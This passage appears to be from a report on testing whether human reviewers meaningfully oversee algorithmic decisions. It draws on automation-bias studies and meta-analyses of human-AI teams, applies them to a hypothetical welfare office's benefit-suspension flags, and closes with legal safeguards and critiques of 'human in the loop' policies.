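Experience helped in both studies, but only the most experienced readers of brain scans were unaffected, and there seem to have been only three of them. The mammogram figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may be because the right suggestions helped. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study as internally strong but cautions against applying its figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

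Reviewers may find it harder to notice what a system has missed than to dismiss a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a pilot study in which ten readers used a commercial tool. When the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases without it. When the tool marked something harmless, they correctly cleared the patient more often than they had without it (39% against 21%). The size of the effect is uncertain because everyone read the cases without AI first and the tool missed a cancer in only 14 cases. Still, an assessor who tests reviewers only with false alarms would not detect this problem.

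Trials with language models show similar results. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) measured automation bias among 44 doctors who could consult GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Each assessed six fictitious patients, and about 70% of the doctors consulted the model. Those who received suggestions containing deliberate errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores than those who received error-free ones, so the training had not fully protected them.

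*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of a remedy for automation bias. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations were wrong in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups faced the same errors, so the trial measures how much the warnings helped, not how large the bias was. A welfare office could use similar warnings only if it had a way to recognise doubtful flags, and it should probably then send fewer of those flags.

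*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment outside medicine. People discussed reasoning questions with a language model that always argued for the right answer, always argued for the wrong one, or argued for each half the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right model persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong model 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time, and the always-right model did no better, at 38%.

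The researchers chose questions that people found hard, so listening to advice was often sensible. Students answering puzzles also differ from caseworkers who handle the same benefit every day. Even so, the result is another reason to tell caseworkers how their cases ended. Seeded cases could give them some of this feedback if the office explains the answers afterwards.

None of these percentages would be a safe estimate for the welfare office. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, time pressure appeared to increase the influence of the AI's suggestions. More experienced pathologists relied on the system less, but the study notes that they may also have ignored good advice. A seeded test includes correct flags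 to detect that mistake.

### Do reviewers behave differently in a test?

A caseworker who suspects that the assessor planted a file will probably read it more carefully, and one who has heard that a test is under way may read everything more carefully for a month. A failure is therefore more convincing than a pass, because a team that misses most errors while expecting a test is unlikely to do better when it doesn't expect one.

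The office can reduce the difference by seeding a few cases every month indefinitely, so that testing becomes a routine part of the job. The assessor can also compare how long caseworkers spend on seeded and real files, and reinvestigate a random sample of real decisions. If caseworkers catch 80% of seeded errors but only 30% of real ones, the seeded cases are too easy or too conspicuous.

The share of errors in the test also affects how reviewers behave. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The welfare office doesn't have this problem, because most of its flags are wrong. But if a system errs once in a hundred outputs, a test with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs would make reviewers more alert than they are in normal work. Seeding errors at the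 real rate is more realistic, but a reviewer would have to handle 4,000 outputs to meet 40 errors.

### When nobody agrees on the right answer

Many decisions involve judgements that competent people disagree about, such as whether a candidate is resourceful or a debtor deserves leniency. Langer and colleagues raise this problem for fairness, which has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once. A seeded-case test that invents an official answer to such a question would only measure whether reviewers agree with whoever wrote the answer.

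Factual questions often still have right answers. Two caseworkers may disagree about whether Ruth's back pay should count as income, but they can check whether her employer's letter mentions it. The assessor can give reviewers a summary that omits the letter and see whether they notice. Planting factual errors of this kind tests for much of what a reviewer is there to catch, even in hiring or sentencing decisions.

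When the dispute is about judgement, the assessor can measure the output's influence without deciding who is right. For example, the assessor could take 60 closed files on which experienced officials disagree, show each file to several reviewers, and choose at random whether each reviewer sees a recommendation to suspend or to continue. If reviewers suspend in 75% of cases when advised to suspend and in 30% when advised to continue, the recommendation alone changed the suspension rate by 45 percentage points. Some influence is reasonable, because an undecided reviewer may sensibly give weight to advice. But if almost all reviewers follow whichever recommendation they see, their own view of the case makes hardly any difference to the outcome.

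## Reaching a verdict and acting on a failure

After testing all four conditions, an assessor still has to judge whether the caseworker or the system decides to stop these payments. Averaging the four findings would be a mistake. A caseworker who scores nine out of ten for reconstruction, comprehension and engagement, but zero on the fourth condition because they have no power to release a payment, averages almost seven even though the system still decides every case.

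### All four, or a judgement of degree?

The simplest rule is that a process passes only if it meets all four conditions. One argument for it is that failing a single condition can be enough to leave the decision to the system, and strength in the others doesn't make up for it. For example, doubling a caseworker's training doesn't give them more time to read. The rule is also hard to game. If an office could offset a weak condition by strengthening another, it would choose the cheapest improvement, usually a training course or a new line in a job description.

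Requiring all four conditions to hold is a demanding rule. If each condition held in 90% of cases and failures were independent, all four would hold in only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of cases. Failures probably cluster, because a caseworker who has no time also doesn't read the file, so the true share is likely between 66% and 90%. An office that scores 90% on each condition therefore can't claim that people made 90% of its decisions.

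One argument for a graded judgement is that the conditions come in degrees. A caseworker may understand most of what a flag means and have nearly enough time. A strict rule needs a pass mark for each condition, but no regulator has set one, and a small difference around the mark could change the legal status of thousands of decisions. The stakes also differ between decisions, and an office that requires 20 minutes of reading for every parking permit will take staff away from people who may lose their rent money. Some of the laws described earlier also don't require all four conditions.

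The office usually decides what counts as "proportionate to the stakes", and it saves money by setting a low standard. An assessor who grades should therefore write down the minimum for each condition before seeing any results.

A reasonable compromise is to require realistic departure and engagement in every process, because without them the reviewer exercises no judgement. How much reconstruction and comprehension she needs would then depend on how much she relies on the output. No court seems to have adopted this rule, but it is close to the ICO's draft advice to consider how heavily a decision relies on profiling that the reviewer can't explain.

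### When the reviewer works from the file

The two approaches give different results when reconstruction is weak but the reviewer decides independently. Suppose the vendor supplies only a score, and nobody in the office can trace how it was produced, but the caseworker reads the payslips, phones the employer and reaches her own conclusion.

An assessor who requires all four conditions would fail this process. The best reason to fail it is that people can't ignore a number they have seen, and the caseworker can't correct for its influence if she doesn't know what went into it. An assessor who grades instead would probably pass it, because the applicant got a judgement on his own circumstances, and the score doesn't need to be explained if the decision doesn't rest on it.

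The second view is better if the caseworker decides from the file. The assessor can check that by hiding the score in a random sample of cases. If she suspends about as often with the score as without it, and gets about as many cases right, the missing explanation matters little to her decisions. The sample has to be fairly large, because with 100 files in each group and a suspension rate of about 35%, a difference of 13 percentage points could be due to chance.

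The assessor also has to check where the file came from. If it contains the payroll record the system matched to the wrong man, the caseworker will read the same mistake and may independently reach the same wrong conclusion. The caseworker needs at least one source the system didn't supply, such as a phone call to the employer. Even then, the office can't tell the applicant why the system picked him, which may breach its duty to explain.

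### The verdict on the welfare office

Suppose payment continues until a caseworker orders a suspension, and the assessor's tests produce these results.

| Condition | Finding | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Caseworkers see the points but not the age of the records | Correct answers on 9 of 20 closed files; an expert with the logs got 19 | Weak |
| Comprehension | Caseworkers know that most flags are wrong, and for whom | They expect 35 of every 100 flags to be right; the office's checked sample gives 30 | Met |
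| Realistic departure | Releasing a payment costs far more than suspending it | Six minutes for a 20-minute file; half an hour of writing for releases only; appraisals count releases | Not met |
| Engagement | Caseworkers rarely weigh a file | 131 of 135 payments suspended; 26 of 30 sampled files contain no enquiry and no reasons specific to the case | Not met |

The process fails under either approach, and the flag in effect decides who loses a payment. Ignorance can't be the explanation, because the caseworkers passed on comprehension. They know that about 95 of the month's flags are wrong, and they suspend nearly everybody anyway. Their working conditions are a much more likely explanation.

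This verdict applies to the process, and individual files may differ. In the sample's four remaining files, a caseworker phoned somebody or wrote her own reasons, so the assessor should look at those files before calling the decisions in them automated.

| Change | What it would do | New verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Send caseworkers on another course | Little, since they already understand the flags | Fails |
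| Show the source and date of each record | Repair reconstruction but leave the pressure to suspend | Fails |
| Drop the extra form and the appraisal count | Free caseworkers to disagree, with time to read about 40 files | Up to 40 decisions could pass; about 95 fail |
| Also keep paying everyone until a caseworker has read the file | Stop the shortage of time from costing applicants money | Could pass under the compromise |
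| Also show the source and date | Remove the last known obstacle | Could pass under either approach |

The last two rows contain the word "could" because removing an obstacle doesn't prove that anyone has started to think about the files, so the assessor has to sample new decisions a few months later. The backlog of unread files would also grow by about 95 a month, so the office would eventually need more staff or fewer flags.

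Meanwhile, many people have already lost money. The office should start with recent movers, because 57 of the 65 flags on them each month are wrong. Rereading those files takes about 22 hours for each past month and could correct well over half of the wrongful suspensions.

### Does a human reviewer improve the result?

After a failure, an office can repair the human step, admit that the system decides, give the system and the caseworker separate tasks, or stop using the system. The choice depends heavily on how well caseworkers and the system each do alone and how well they do together.

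*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23), although most organisations assume that the combination is best.

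| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Separate tasks assigned in advance | 0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

One of the pooled studies illustrates the third and fourth rows. It used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. That seems plausible, but the meta-analysis can't prove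 it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their review for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. It is reassuring that the results agree with the earlier review, which was done by hand.

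Both reviews measure average performance. As Vaccaro and colleagues point out, it may be worth including people who lower the average slightly if they prevent rare mistakes that do terrible harm. A particular office also can't decide what to do from the averages. In the earlier example of hiding the flag at random, caseworkers were better than the system, but seeing its flag made them much worse. They were right about 75 of 100 flagged applicants when they didn't see the flag and 46 when they did, while suspending all 100 would have been right for 30.

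Judges are a useful comparison because they have strong authority and make real decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. The best study is the first randomised trial in real courts, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without the tool. A related analysis found that the recommendations alone would have been wrong more often than the judges alone.

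Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is no sign of judges relying on these tools too much, partly because judges override them so often. The trial is better evidence for this than the overrides are, since judges can override a tool often and still do so badly. The review is not based on a systematic search, and nearly all of its studies are American. It cites an older meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found that the tools were associated with somewhat less imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

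In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm when they departed from it, apparently because they noticed aggravating circumstances that it didn't use. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted very little. An office that wants to keep a human step should therefore find out which of its reviewers improve on the system and what they look at.

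### When the reviewer is biased too

Many people want a human reviewer mainly as a protection against discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a European Commission Joint Research Centre test of this protection with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. Some chose without AI, while others saw recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

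The participants followed both AIs equally often, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

Participants did not seem to obey the AI blindly. Even when it rated one applicant well ahead, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. The AI's bias still affected the results, even though participants departed from its advice freely and partly to suit their own preferences.

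Participants had a few euros at stake and couldn't meet the applicants or ask for a document, so real recruiters might do better. But the experiment is good evidence that a reviewer can know about a bias, be free to reject the recommendation, and still pass the bias on. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

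### Repair the human step or admit that the system decides

Repair makes most sense where reviewers are better than the system or can find out things it doesn't know, and where a mistake is hard to undo. The welfare office meets all of these conditions. It should begin by removing the appraisal count and the extra form, which would take almost no effort. Giving reviewers enough time is the hard part, because the office would have to find another 31.5 hours a month for them to read every file.

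Given the findings of the Joint Research Centre experiment, a repair should also check who benefits from overrides. If caseworkers release 60% of wrongly flagged applicants with local names and 30% of the others, they are exercising judgement, but the office has a new problem of unequal treatment. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which is sensible if the groups are large enough for the figures to be reliable.

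Alternatively, the office can keep the process and stop claiming that a person decides. Organisations seldom do this. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a 2024 government survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported automated decision-making. In separate research on organisations that use AI, 84% said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support". Some of these classifications are surely right, but a survey can't show how many of the reported checks would pass the four conditions.

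An organisation that acknowledges that its decisions are solely automated must provide safeguards. For decisions based on a contract or explicit consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires that a person can at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the automation, the statute itself must contain suitable safeguards. The UK's Article 22C requires much the same safeguards and adds a duty to tell people about the decision.

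These safeguards restore human review, but only for people who ask for it. Under the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, this reviewer should meet much the same standard as someone making the original decision, and should also consider anything new from the person affected. An office therefore can't answer a complaint by rubber-stamping the decision again, but it can spend its reading time on far fewer files.

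That is worthwhile when the system is better than the staff, the office can quickly reverse mistakes, and people are likely to complain about them. Some systems may be much better than staff. A simulation of bail decisions cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggested that following an algorithm could reduce crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7%, but nobody has shown such a gain in a real court. The simulation measured crime mainly as failure to appear in court.

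It is a poor choice for the welfare office, whose flags are wrong 70% of the time. If a third of the 95 wrongly flagged applicants complained and all won, about 63 people a month would still lose money they were owed. The legal limits on automated suspensions, described earlier, would also apply.

### Divide the work or stop using the system

A third possibility is to stop having a person and a system work on the same question. Under one proposal for judges, AI would take over whole tasks that never needed a judge, such as transcribing a hearing or sorting documents, and the judge would do the rest without it. Where the human and AI contributions are too interwoven to separate, a court would have to choose deliberately between human and machine, even if that means keeping AI out of some tasks altogether. The argument is that a judge who only supervises an AI gradually loses vigilance and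 skill, so the AI ends up deciding without anyone having chosen to let it.

The evidence for dividing work between people and AI is encouraging but limited. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments assigned separate tasks in advance, and their average gain could easily have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that some division of labour was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever did better alone, people or AI. But they call the analysis exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

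At the welfare office, the system could compare records and list every mismatch with its source and date, without giving a score or recommendation. Elena's list would read "The form and the January register copy show different addresses." The caseworker would decide what the mismatch means. The office could also keep using the score to select files, but hide it from the caseworkers and mix in some unflagged applications.

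An office can easily abuse this option by relabelling the old process, for example by announcing that the system "assesses the evidence" and the caseworker "takes the decision". The division is real only if the caseworker can do her part without adopting the system's answer to the same question. A list of mismatches can still mislead her if it leaves one out, so the assessor should test it just like an AI summary.

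The last option is to stop using the system, which is right if nobody can trace the output, if the vendor won't allow tests, or if caseworkers do better without the system and the office can't separate the tasks. But without the system, the office would probably find fewer irregular applications. If it read 135 applications chosen at random, it would expect to find about 7 of the month's 50 irregular ones, whereas the 135 flagged applications contain 40. The welfare office's system is good at choosing which files to read but bad at deciding whose payment to stop, so dividing the work and making the repairs to working conditions looks like the best response.

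### Objections to testing the reviewer

Some critics think the effort to make human oversight work is misguided. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that most evidence shows people can't provide the protection these policies promise. He argues that the policies then do harm by creating a false sense of security and making vendors and policymakers less accountable for their systems. Green calls this "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms", in a passage quoted in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026). Wilson and colleagues compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, since an organisation can use it to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does.

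Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and then submit the justification for public review and approval. The four conditions can supply that evidence, which is the best reply to Green. If an office has to show how many wrong flags its caseworkers catch, it can no longer rely on a caseworker's signature. The research on judges also suggests that Green is too pessimistic about some reviewers.

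This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose the welfare office repairs its process and passes the test. Its system still flags 95 people a month by mistake, and the office may cite the pass as a reason to keep the system. The assessor should report the share of wrong flags alongside the verdict, and someone other than the caseworkers should decide whether a system with that record is worth using.

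The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish also argues, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), that when an automated system fails, the nearest human absorbs the blame. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas this human protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots, who had to take over, misread the situation. A caseworker whose name is on 131 suspensions would be in a similar position if a newspaper found out that most were wrong.

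A careless test could make this worse by producing evidence against the caseworker. But a finding that she had six minutes per case and faced a penalty for disagreeing with the AI is about the best defence she could have. The assessor's verdict should therefore name the manager who set those terms. If the process passes, it becomes fairer to hold a caseworker responsible for ignoring a payslip, though not for a wrong record that she had no way to check.

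The hardest objection to answer concerns the applicant. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) complains that research on oversight centres on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks it matters at least as much whether the person subject to the decision "retains room to understand, question, and reshape" it. Ji writes mainly about life-shaping choices, such as a career, but the complaint also applies well to a welfare office. A decision could meet all four conditions even if Elena hears nothing until her payment stops.

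A careful caseworker will often phone Elena, which helps her and is strong evidence of engagement, but she still depends on the caseworker deciding to call. A decision that passes the test can also leave her worse off legally, because if the caseworker's involvement is meaningful, she loses the specific rights in Article 22(3) or Article 22C to have a person look at the decision again. She may still have an ordinary benefit appeal, but a rejected job applicant may have nothing comparable.

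The best reply is to make the applicant's rights a requirement that doesn't depend on the verdict. The office could tell every flagged applicant which records don't match, give her a week to answer before a caseworker decides, and let her ask for a second caseworker afterwards. Elena would probably send her tenancy agreement, which would give the first caseworker better evidence than anything on the screen.
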